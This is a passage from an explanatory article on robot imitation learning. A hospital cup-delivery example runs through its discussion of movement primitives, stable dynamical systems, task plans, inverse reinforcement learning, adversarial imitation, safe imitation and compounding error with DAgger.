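The weights come from rearranging the equation. Suppose $K = 1$ and $D = 2$, with distances in centimetres and times in seconds, and the nurse's cup has 60 cm to go and is moving at a steady 5 cm/s. The spring and damper alone would accelerate it at $60 - 10 = 50$ cm/s². Its actual acceleration was zero, so the forcing term must contribute $-50$ cm/s². Repeating this for every recorded moment gives a curve, and linear regression finds the weights that fit it. One demonstration can be enough, because the spring and damper,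 which bring the cup to the goal, need no data. Ijspeert and colleagues' method also covers rhythmic movements by replacing the fixed goal with a repeating cycle.

If someone moves the table, the software changes $g$ and the same weights produce a stretched version of the movement. This stretching can distort the movement badly. Suppose that during the demonstration the table is 1 cm higher than the trolley and the nurse lifts the cup 15 cm on the way. If the table is later 6 cm higher than the trolley, the factor $(g - y_0)$ is six times as large, and the arm would lift the cup 90 cm. Pastor, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Learning and Generalization of Motor Skills by Learning from Demonstration*, reformulated the equation to adapt to new start and goal positions without such distortions.

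The clock causes a different problem, because in the basic version it keeps running whatever happens to the arm. If the patient holds the arm still for ten seconds, much of the forcing term has faded by the time she lets go. The arm will still reach the table, but it may take a straighter path and hit the water jug that the nurse steered around. Designers can slow the clock when the arm falls behind. The basic equation doesn't represent obstacles, so they can also add a term for them, as researchers did in PACO-PLUS, a European project that used a human demonstration to teach a robot to serve water.

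### Stable dynamical systems

A stable dynamical system does away with the clock. It assigns a velocity to every position,

$$\dot{x} = f(x),$$

so after a push the arm simply follows the velocity for wherever it now is. The difficulty is that a velocity field fitted freely to recordings may contain places where the arm stops early, circles forever or heads off into the room. Billard, Mirrazavi and Figueroa (2022), in *Learning and adaptive control for robots*, note that checking a nonlinear system for such behaviour isn't easy. Engineers have traditionally approximated the system by a linear one near a point, estimated its stability numerically or solved special cases by hand.

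Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011), in *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models*, avoided the check by allowing only stable fields during training. Their method, the Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems (SEDS), blends several linear fields that all point to the same target $x^*$:

$$f(x) = \sum_k h_k(x)\,A_k\,(x - x^*).$$

The blending weights $h_k(x)$ are never negative and add up to 1. They come from a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped regions fitted to the demonstrations. Training adjusts the regions and the matrices $A_k$ to match the expert's velocities while keeping every $A_k + A_k^\top$ negative definite. This constraint ensures that each linear field brings the hand closer to the target from any position.

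The proof that the blend also reaches the target uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falling along every possible motion. The energy of a ball rolling to rest in a bowl behaves in much the same way. For SEDS, half the squared distance to the target will do:

$$V(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x^* \rVert^2, \qquad \dot{V} = \sum_k h_k(x)\,(x - x^*)^\top A_k\,(x - x^*) < 0.$$

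Because every term in the sum is negative or zero and at least one is negative, $V$ keeps falling until the hand arrives.

In one dimension, let $x$ be the cup's distance in centimetres from its place on the table. The target is then 0, and a negative velocity moves the cup toward it. Suppose training produces two linear pieces for the velocity, $-0.1x$ far from the table and $-0.5x$ near it.

| Distance $x$ (cm) | Weight of the "far" piece | Velocity (cm/s) | $V$ | Rate of change of $V$ |
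|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | −8 | 3,200 | −640 |
| 60 | 0.75 | −12 | 1,800 | −720 |
| 40 | 0.5 | −12 | 800 | −480 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 | 50 | −50 |

The cup speeds up and then slows down, much as a person would move it. If somebody knocks the arm back from 40 cm to 60 cm, $V$ jumps from 800 to 1,800 and then falls again. Without the constraint, the piece near the table might have been $-0.5x + 1.5$, perhaps because the nurse tended to pause just above the surface. That velocity is zero at 3 cm, so the arm would stop there and drop the cup if it opened its gripper.

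The guarantee restricts which movements the robot can learn. Since $V$ depends only on distance, the hand must get closer to the target at every moment. If a nurse first draws the cup back from the edge of the trolley, away from the bed, SEDS can't reproduce the movement. Calinon adds that the constrained fitting problem becomes difficult in many dimensions. Some later methods instead learn a smooth, reversible warping of space that turns simple motions into curved ones. Because the warping is reversible, every path still ends at the target.

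### What the guarantee covers

The robot's hand will approach the target from any starting point, provided the target is in the right place, the motors deliver the velocities the equation specifies, and nobody keeps pushing the hand. This is useful on a ward, where people may bump into the robot, but a network trained by behavioral cloning ordinarily has no comparable guarantee.

But the guarantee doesn't limit how long the motion takes or how fast the arm moves. In the example, moving from 10 cm away to within a millimetre takes about nine seconds. If someone pushed the arm 2 metres from the table, the "far" piece would send it back at 20 cm per second, faster than the nurse ever moved a full cup. Designers can cap the speed without losing the proof, since $V$ still falls, only more slowly.

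The larger gaps concern what the equation leaves out. If the patient's hand is between the cup and the table and isn't in the model, the arm moves towards the table as if the hand weren't there. If other software selects the wrong bedside table, the arm converges on that table and delivers hot water to the wrong patient. If the camera system misjudges the table's position by 15 cm, the arm converges on a point in the air beside it. Contact is a further difficulty. Ravichandar and colleagues list stability in contact among the problems that learning from demonstration inherits from control theory, and Calinon notes that most research on movement primitives has dealt with movements without contact.

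### One demonstration for several robots

The arm may also be unable to move at the commanded velocities. A joint can reach the end of its range, or the arm can approach a singularity, a posture such as a fully straightened elbow in which the hand can't move in some direction however the joints turn. Near a singularity, even a slow hand movement may require the joints to turn very fast. A velocity field that is stable in theory can therefore fail on a real arm, and where it fails varies from arm to arm.

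Gupta, Salunkhe and Billard addressed this in *Demonstrate once, execute on many* (*Science Robotics*, 2026). The study received wide attention in April through an NPR report, *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* (NHPR, 2026). "Self-aware" here refers to a mathematical description of the arm's own mechanics, which the researchers call kinematic intelligence.

The method belongs to the family of stable dynamical systems. According to The Debrief's *Robots Are Learning Complex Tasks by Watching Humans and Other Robots*, it extracts a "globally stable dynamical system" from one or more demonstrations. The researchers also classified arms with three rotating joints, which many commercial robots are built from, by their joint limits, their singularities and how the postures they can reach connect to one another. They built these constraints into the control policy instead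 of correcting the movement after learning.

In one test, a person traced the letters of a word and robots with different designs reproduced them. EPFL's *How to teach the same skill to different robots* (2026) describes another test, in which motion-capture equipment recorded a person sliding a wooden block from a conveyor belt to a workbench, then setting it on a table, and finally tossing it into a basket. Three different commercial robots then each performed part of the sequence, and it still worked when the researchers reassigned the steps. The Debrief reports that a single human demonstration was enough. Neither account gives a success rate or a number of trials.

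EPFL describes the result as safe in the sense that each robot stays within its mechanical limits. The researchers still hope to add the ability to work alongside people. Robert Platt, a roboticist at Northeastern University, told NPR that the work was a "breakthrough" but that his field hasn't agreed on the best way to make robots effective through machine learning. Gupta told NPR that rules on who may operate a robot, and how, should come "really soon".

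### Learning a task plan

A stable motion covers one movement with one goal. Delivering the cup takes several movements, so the arm also needs a task plan that specifies when each one may begin. Pastor and colleagues linked motions to plans with a library of recorded movements labelled by task and context, such as grasping, placing and releasing. A plan can then refer to a movement by name and specify its start and goal.

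To learn a plan from recordings, software first has to cut them into steps. Useful signs of a boundary between steps include the gripper opening or closing, the hand nearly coming to rest and an object starting to move. Some developers now give the job to a multimodal language model, which handles images as well as text, but video from several cameras takes a lot of computation to process and quickly uses up the input the model can accept. Le Fil Robotique's *KiRoSe* (2026) reports that the KiRoSe method makes this more efficient by using data on the robot's own motion.

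The software then compares the recordings to infer which steps must happen in a fixed order. If the nurse always grasps the cup before lifting it, the plan keeps that order. If she sometimes moves the magazines before fetching the cup and sometimes afterwards, the plan allows either order. With only a few recordings, the software can treat a habit as a requirement. Even if the nurse chose the order of two steps by tossing a coin, five recordings would all show the same order one time in sixteen.

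Conditions come from a similar comparison. A simple method treats every fact that held each time a step began as a requirement, and whatever changed during the step as its effect. If, in all fifty recordings, the table was clear when the nurse lowered the cup, "table clear" becomes a requirement. If the ceiling light was always on, "light on" becomes one too. The method can only use facts that the software can detect. If it can't detect the patient's hand, "hand out of the way" can't appear in the plan, even if the nurse always waited for it.

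Conditions also let the robot change its plan. SymSkill, a system from the University of Pennsylvania, can carry out tasks of up to 12 steps after five minutes of video demonstrations, and it replans when something unexpected happens, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot apprend en 5 minutes des tâches complexes de 12 étapes* (2026). Yifei Simon Shao led the work in the laboratory of Nadia Figueroa, who co-wrote the slides on stability, and the team tested the system in simulation and on a real arm. In the typical task, the robot takes a banana out of a covered pot. If someone puts the lid back on, a robot with an explicit plan can return to the step that removes it. Long sequences are still difficult, though. If each of 12 steps worked 99% of the time and failures were independent, the whole task would succeed only 89% of the time.

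A safety reviewer can read an explicit plan. She can delete the condition "light on", notice that no condition mentions the patient's hand, and ask what the arm does if the table is still covered after a minute. She can also have each step tested separately, and after an accident she can see from the log which step was running and which conditions the software had evaluated as true. With a single network that turns images into joint speeds, she would have to infer most of this from the robot's behaviour.

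However, a condition that is easy to read may depend on a component that is hard to interpret. For example, a neural network may decide from a camera image whether the condition "table clear" is true. Suppose magazines cover the table on one trip in ten, and the network mistakes a covered table for a clear one in 5% of those cases. The arm would then lower hot water onto the magazines about once in 200 trips, even though it was following a correct plan.

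## Inferring what the expert is trying to achieve

A task plan specifies what the arm should do next, but not why the nurse carries the cup the way she does. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer her reason by assuming that she is pursuing a hidden reward function. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) trace the idea to work on "inverse optimal control" in 1964 and the current name to 1998.

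A reward function can still apply in situations where the recorded actions don't. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose developers used demonstrations to infer a reward function that scored its footsteps, which the robot could then use to plan its steps on different terrain. Similarly, if the ward staff moved the trolley to the other side of the bed, the arm could compute a new route that kept the cup upright, even though no recording started from the trolley's new position.

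### Which rewards fit the demonstrations

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with an expert whose policy is optimal and fully known, and described every reward function that would make it so. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition in a few lines. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the total reward that the expert can expect from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards discounted. If the reward depends only on the state, her action in $s$ can't change the reward for $s$ itself, only where she goes next. Her choice $\pi(s)$ is therefore optimal if it leads to states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action $a$ would lead to:

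$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

Here $P$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. The condition must hold in every state and for every alternative action. It rules out many reward functions but leaves many others, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward under which the expert's choices are better than the alternatives by a wide margin.

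Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. But other ambiguity matters when the robot meets a new situation. In all fifty recordings, the nurse keeps the cup nearly upright, moves it no faster than 15 centimetres per second and spills nothing. The goals "keep the cup upright", "move the cup slowly" and "keep the water in the cup" fit these recordings equally well.

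Now suppose the patient's hand appears in the way, and the arm has to move the cup 9 centimetres sideways within 0.3 seconds to miss it. A robot that keeps the cup slow moves it at most 4.5 centimetres and hits the hand. A robot that keeps the cup upright can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and miss the hand, but the acceleration tilts the water's surface, raising it about 0.8 centimetres at one side of a cup 8 centimetres wide. If the water was half a centimetre below the rim, it spills. A robot whose goal is to keep the water in the cup would tilt the cup by about 11 degrees to match the slope of the water.

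A recording of the nurse making this swerve would show which explanation was right, but a hospital is unlikely to stage the swerve with hot water and a patient.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a robot can perform almost as well as the expert even if nobody ever finds her true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties such as the tilt of the cup:

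$$R(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a), \qquad \lVert w \rVert \le 1.$$

The features $f$ are known and the weights $w$ are not. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the total of each feature that policy $\pi$ is expected to accumulate over a trip, again with later steps discounted. The expected reward is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, and the difference between the robot and the expert, whose policy is $\pi_E$, has a simple bound:

$$\lvert w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E) \rvert \;\le\; \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E) \rVert.$$

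Suppose the features are tilt, speed and closeness to the patient, and the nurse's totals, suitably scaled, are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05. If the robot's totals are 0.12, 0.28 and 0.06, the difference between the two sets of totals has a length of 0.03. The robot's reward is then within 0.03 of the nurse's, whatever importance she gives to each feature.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and searches for the weights under which the expert outperforms it by the largest margin. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights. The algorithm repeats these two steps, each time searching for weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far, until the margin is small. Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes only a few rounds.

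The guarantee depends on the list of features. If the nurse also avoids passing over the patient's face and no feature measures that, the robot can match all three totals and still carry hot water over the face. The guarantee also covers only averages. If the nurse tilts the cup by 2 degrees on average, a robot that holds it at 1.1 degrees on 99 trips and on its side on the hundredth has almost the same average.

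Many policies can match the same features. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random of them, on the grounds that it adds no assumptions beyond the match itself. Their method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, gives each possible trip $\tau$ the probability

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot f(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\,w \cdot f(\tau')}},$$

where $f(\tau)$ is the trip's feature totals and the sum runs over all possible trips. The expert usually takes good routes but sometimes takes worse ones. If three routes score 0, −1 and −2, she takes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Two equally good routes around the water jug are equally likely, so the model doesn't average them into a collision. (This formula suits tasks in which actions have predictable effects, and a later version covers random ones.)

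Training finds the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the weights is the nurse's average features minus those the model expects:

$$\nabla_w \log P = \bar{f}_{E} - \mathbb{E}_{P(\tau \mid w)}\left[f(\tau)\right].$$

If the nurse tilts the cup less than the model predicts, training increases the penalty on tilt, and it stops changing the weights once the predicted features match the nurse's. The learned reward would probably penalise both tilt and speed, since the nurse keeps both low. During the swerve, the robot would then trade tilt against speed at a rate that nobody has checked in such a situation. Unless a designer had included spilling as a feature, nothing in the reward would make the robot tilt the cup to keep the water in.

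### Separating goals from mistakes

The maximum-entropy model treats the expert's mistakes as random, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. If the remote control responds late, the nurse may overshoot the table on every trip. The model would then treat the overshoot as something she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about her mistakes. They model the person as a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her skill, habits and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

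Their first result takes one line to prove. For any reward at all, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour, because a planner may ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. The nurse's trips therefore fit all of these accounts:

| What the nurse wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To keep the water in the cup | Competently, with a few lapses |
| To spill the water | By doing the opposite of what would achieve it |
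| Nothing | By habit, whatever she wants |
| To make exactly these movements | By always taking the action she likes best at that moment |

More recordings don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict perfectly what the nurse would do in every situation. The problem is therefore worse than the choice between "upright" and "slow", which a recorded swerve could settle. A robot that acts on the wrong account of the nurse's goals could also do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible under some reward consistent with the observations.

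Choosing the simplest account of the nurse's behaviour can't distinguish her goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. Given a program for the nurse's behaviour, a few more lines are enough to express "she acts from habit" or "she wants exactly these movements". Adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, turns a description of a competent nurse into a description of one who wants to spill and always fails.

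They also argue that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify every bias and its strength. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and program length also depends on the programming language. The argument about minus signs is more secure, since it only requires a language that makes reversing a sign easy.

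But developers don't have to start from simplicity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few assumptions about how people plan will let an observer infer the rest from enough data. People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes, which suggests that they share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Evans and colleagues, who built some of these assumptions into algorithms that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. They also see promise in a method that starts with a planner whose errors are random and adapts it to a person whose errors are systematic.

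Suppose the nurse can pass the patient slowly or quickly and chooses the slow option on 90% of trips. If her errors are random, as in the maximum-entropy model, the slow option must score $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ higher than the quick one. If she always does the opposite of what she wants, it scores 2.2 lower. Assuming that nurses are at least roughly competent rules out the second answer.

Suppose the delay in the remote control also makes operators slow down. In a test with an empty cup, they choose the slow option 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.0. If the two effects add together, the delay explains 1.0 of the 2.2, and concern about the hot water explains the other 1.2. This calculation assumes that operators have no reason of their own to move an empty cup slowly. That is a judgement about what people want, and recordings of their behaviour can't confirm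 it. A safety reviewer would have to assess it separately, because a wrong assumption can lead a robot to confidently pursue the wrong goal.

### Using a classifier instead of a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is often slow because many algorithms rerun reinforcement learning each time they adjust the reward. Feature matching is faster in large problems, but it generally fails to imitate the expert unless designers choose the features very carefully. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proposed a method that avoids both difficulties by learning the policy directly.

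"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" first proves that if a maximum-entropy method infers an unrestricted reward, optimising that reward gives a policy that encounters each combination of state and action exactly as often as the expert does. A developer could therefore match these frequencies directly, without inferring a reward. But an exact match isn't practical, because fifty recordings contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and the robot would have to avoid all the others just because they weren't recorded.

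Ho and Ermon's method uses a classifier to make the comparison less strict. The classifier $D(s,a)$ is a neural network that estimates the probability that a pair of state and action came from the robot rather than the expert. Training looks for the policy and classifier that solve

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\log(1 - D(s,a))\right] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

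where $H$ measures the randomness of the policy and $\lambda$ sets how much that randomness counts. In each round, the robot attempts the task, the computer adjusts the classifier to separate the new attempts from the demonstrations, and then it changes the policy slightly to lower the average of $\log D$.

Suppose the cup tilts by 5 degrees in 3% of the robot's steps but 1% of the nurse's. The best classifier gives such steps $D = 3/(3+1) = 0.75$, so $\log D$ is about −0.29. If a tilt of 1 degree is three times as common in the nurse's steps, $D$ is 0.25 and $\log D$ is about −1.39. A lower $\log D$ is better, so the next policy tilts the cup less. When the frequencies match everywhere, $D$ is always one half, and changing the policy no longer lowers $\log D$.

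This method requires practice because the robot has to run its current policy to measure how often that policy tilts the cup, and measure again whenever the policy changes. The recordings only show how often the nurse tilts it. Ho and Ermon needed about as much practice as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. They suggested saving time by starting from a policy trained by behaviour cloning, which needs no practice. Practising in a simulator avoids real spills, but the results carry over only if the simulator reproduces the sloshing of the water and the movements of patients well enough.

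Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. On most of the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the humanoid task, it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. The experts were computer policies trained on the true reward, so the tests didn't include the habits and systematic mistakes of human teachers.

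### Rewards based on chosen features of the motion

The classifier's output acts as a reward, but it is hard to inspect. A designer can instead choose some features of the motion, such as joint angles and the position of the hand, and reward the robot for staying close to a recording:

$$r_t = -\sum_i \beta_i\, \lVert f_i(s_t) - f_i(\hat{s}_t) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat{s}_t$ is the recorded state at the same point in the movement, and the weights $\beta_i$ set how much each feature counts. These features describe how closely the robot follows a particular movement, whereas Abbeel and Ng's describe what the expert might care about.

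*Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) compares rewards based on chosen features with rewards from classifiers. Newer classifiers often classify short stretches of motion, typically two to eight frames, and don't need recorded actions. Chosen features give the robot detailed feedback at every step, reproduce fine details well and are easier to interpret, but they can make the robot follow the recording too closely. If the patient reaches for the cup, the robot still earns more reward for being where the nurse was at that point in the recording. Classifiers give the robot more freedom to deviate and can learn from large, unsorted collections of recordings.

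Classifiers can also fail. Early in training, the robot's attempts may be so poor that the classifier identifies all of them as the robot's with near certainty, so small improvements barely change the reward. Later, the policy may settle on a few movements that the classifier can't distinguish from the expert's. For example, the arm might always pass the jug on the left, although the nurse used both sides.

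Li and colleagues also argue that designers who use classifiers must still choose and weight features, contrary to common belief. Designers decide which measurements the classifier receives, and the scale of each measurement affects how much it counts. A designer who leaves out the distance to the patient's hand therefore has the same problem with either method. The survey finds that neither method is better in general, and it attributes success in moving from simulation to real robots mostly to other techniques, such as varying the simulator's physics during training.

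### Learning what the expert avoids

A reward lets the robot trade one goal against another, but some of the nurse's rules are limits that no gain can offset. For example, saving a few seconds never justifies carrying hot water over a patient's face. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes that the reward is known and infers such limits from higher-reward options that the expert passed up. If the route over the bed is shorter and the nurse never takes it, something probably forbids it. Many sets of limits can explain the same recordings, so these methods usually look for the smallest set that does.

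Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, propose a method called SafeQIL that doesn't try to list the limits. It assumes that the demonstrations are safe and that the robot can practise and observe its task reward. The robot never observes the limits, or the cost it incurs by breaking them. A classifier $\phi(s)$ estimates the probability that a state belongs with those in the demonstrations, and the method then combines task reward $r$ and safety as

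$$R_t = \phi(s_t)\, r(s_t,a_t) + (1-\phi(s_t)) \log \phi(s_t).$$

With a task reward of 1, a state that looks familiar ($\phi = 0.8$) is worth about 0.76, and an unfamiliar one ($\phi = 0.1$) is worth about −1.97. SafeQIL also discourages estimates of future reward that are higher for an unfamiliar state than for a comparable demonstrated one. Actions that lead back to familiar states still score better, so the robot can learn to recover.

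An earlier method multiplies the safety estimates for all the steps in a trip. If each of 200 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, the whole trip scores only 13%, which can make the robot too cautious to do anything useful. To avoid this, SafeQIL evaluates each step separately.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks: reaching a goal among hazards, circling within boundaries, pressing buttons and pushing an object. A person demonstrated each task 40 times, controlling the robot by keyboard. The table gives the average safety cost per attempt, followed by the task reward. VICRL is an earlier method that infers explicit limits, and the last column shows ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't take safety into account.

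| Task | Human | SafeQIL | VICRL | No safety term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 / 11.4 | 34 / 5.3 | 63 / 21.9 | 49 / 27.5 |
| Circle | 0 / 24.3 | 29 / 27.1 | 5 / 26.3 | 392 / 58.8 |
| Buttons | 0 / 14.1 | 70 / −3.8 | 35 / −14.1 | 299 / 19.5 |
| Pushing | 0 / 7.5 | 57 / −0.6 | 56 / −9.1 | 245 / 1.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the human demonstrator's cost was zero on every task. VICRL, which infers explicit limits, had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although the difference on the pushing task was negligible. Papadopoulos and Vouros's own figures therefore don't support their conclusion that SafeQIL consistently has lower costs than methods of this kind. SafeQIL earned more reward than VICRL on the button and pushing tasks, but its reward on both was still negative, so some of the reduction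 in cost may have come from failing to do the task. In a related test on the goal task, a version of SafeQIL without the training term based on demonstrations had a cost of only 8, but its reward was −3.7.

The results also varied between training runs. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost over three runs was 73, larger than the average cost. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 40 to as many as 320 generally made the results worse on the two tasks where the researchers tried it. They suspect that the demonstrator's strategy changed between sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions.

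Safe demonstrations contain no examples of forbidden states, so a state may be missing because it is dangerous or because the nurse never needed to enter it. For example, she never carries the cup over the bed or behind the trolley. If both routes are longer than the one she takes, the recordings contain no evidence for treating them differently. A cautious method would avoid both, so the arm might stop when the only clear route is behind the trolley. A more permissive method would allow both.

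The recordings don't show exactly where a limit lies, either. If the cup never comes within 12 centimetres of the patient's hand, the nurse's limit could be 11 centimetres or 2. The recordings also don't show how serious a violation would be. They include neither bumping the drip stand nor scalding the patient, so a robot can't learn from them that scalding is worse. The nurse could supply some of this information by saying "never carry it over the bed". Engineers need the same kind of information to define the set of safe states that a barrier function helps to keep a robot within.

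## Why small errors grow, and how correction by the expert helps

Like recordings of a good driver, the nurse's recordings contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. If the learned policy lets the arm drift 2 centimetres towards the bed, the cup is somewhere the nurse never held it. The policy is more likely to make an error there, so the arm may drift further. This compounding error results from *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot encounters in use.

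### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss from compounding error can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it is still in situations like those the expert recorded. In the worst case, the first wrong action takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets every remaining step wrong too. Step $t$ is then a lost step if the first error came at step $t$ or earlier. The policy had $t$ chances to make that error, so the probability is at most $t\varepsilon$. Adding this up over all $T$ steps gives

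$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lost steps}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\varepsilon \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \;\approx\; \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}.$$

A trip twice as long can therefore lose four times as many steps.

Take $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 500$, which for the hospital arm is a trip of 50 seconds. The chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. The worst-case expected loss is about 125 of the 500 steps. If errors had no effect on later steps, the policy would get only half a step wrong on average. (The sum slightly overestimates the loss. If errors at different steps are independent, the exact figure is about 107.)

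The published bound is twice as large. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a rollout, $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert's. The factor of one half disappears because $\varepsilon$ is now an average over all steps, and the errors may come early. If every error happened on the first step, its probability there would be 0.5, and the expected loss would be 250 steps. In some tasks the loss really does grow this fast, so no better guarantee holds for every task.

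The bound depends on how $\varepsilon$ and the cost are defined. $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert encounters, including ones outside the training data. A low error on the training recordings doesn't show that $\varepsilon$ is low. The cost of a single step lies between 0 and 1, so an analyst who counts lost steps gives scalding a patient the same weight as holding the cup slightly off course. The bound also allows for a policy that never recovers from an error, but many robots recover from some of their errors and lose less than the bound allows.

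### DAgger

More recordings of good trips do little to solve this problem, because they cover the same situations again. Ross and colleagues instead collect the expert's answers in the situations that the learner gets itself into. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the computer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot performs the task with its current policy, and the computer stores every observation.
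3. For each observation, the expert gives the action she would have taken.
4. The computer adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything. The process then returns to step 2.

If the arm drifts towards the bed in one round, the nurse labels those images with "move away from the bed", and the next policy trains on that correction. In early rounds, the expert can also control the robot for some of the steps, since the first policies may get into situations that later ones never will. After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

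With enough rounds, the guarantee becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon + \text{constant}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in situations that the learned policies meet, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the nurse can always bring the cup back on course with a loss of 5 steps. With the earlier numbers, the middle term is $5 \times 500 \times 0.001 = 2.5$ steps, compared with 125. But if the wrong action spills the water, the nurse can't undo it, so $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left, which makes the bound quadratic again. Correction therefore helps much more with drift than with damage that can't be undone.

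The comparison also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because $\varepsilon$ may be higher when the policy has to learn a wider range of situations. The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ and a strongly convex loss function, which deep neural networks generally don't provide.

In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and a simple linear controller steered five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. With ordinary behaviour cloning, extra laps by the expert didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly alike. A method from the 2010 paper still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds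 and never fell after 15.

In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of what to do when standing against one, and Mario often got stuck there. The policies trained with DAgger learned to get free, and with them Mario travelled about 3,000 units per stage out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. DAgger helped less in a third test, which involved reading handwritten words letter by letter. It raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong letter affects only a small part of the next input, so there is less compounding error to remove.

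### When the length of the task stops mattering

These results suggested that behaviour cloning is inherently worse on long tasks and that correction by the expert is the cure. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, questioned this. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which for one recording is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t).$$

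A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this loss measures the probability the policy assigns to the whole recorded sequence of actions. The earlier analysis counted errors step by step.

A guarantee on how often a learned policy departs from the expert can be independent of the length of the task. Suppose a network can represent 1,000 policies, one of which is exactly the nurse's, and each policy picks a single action in every situation. The developer rejects every policy that disagrees with the nurse anywhere in 200 recorded trips. A policy that would depart from her choices on 5% of trips has a probability of $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.000035, of passing this test. Even with 1,000 candidates, the chance that any policy this bad passes is below 4%. The developer can therefore be about 96% confident that the remaining policy departs from the nurse on fewer than 5% of trips, whether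 a trip has 200 steps or 2,000.

Foster and colleagues proved a general version that covers policies with random actions. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the learned policy's shortfall in reward is at most about

$$\frac{R \log \lvert \Pi \rvert}{n},$$

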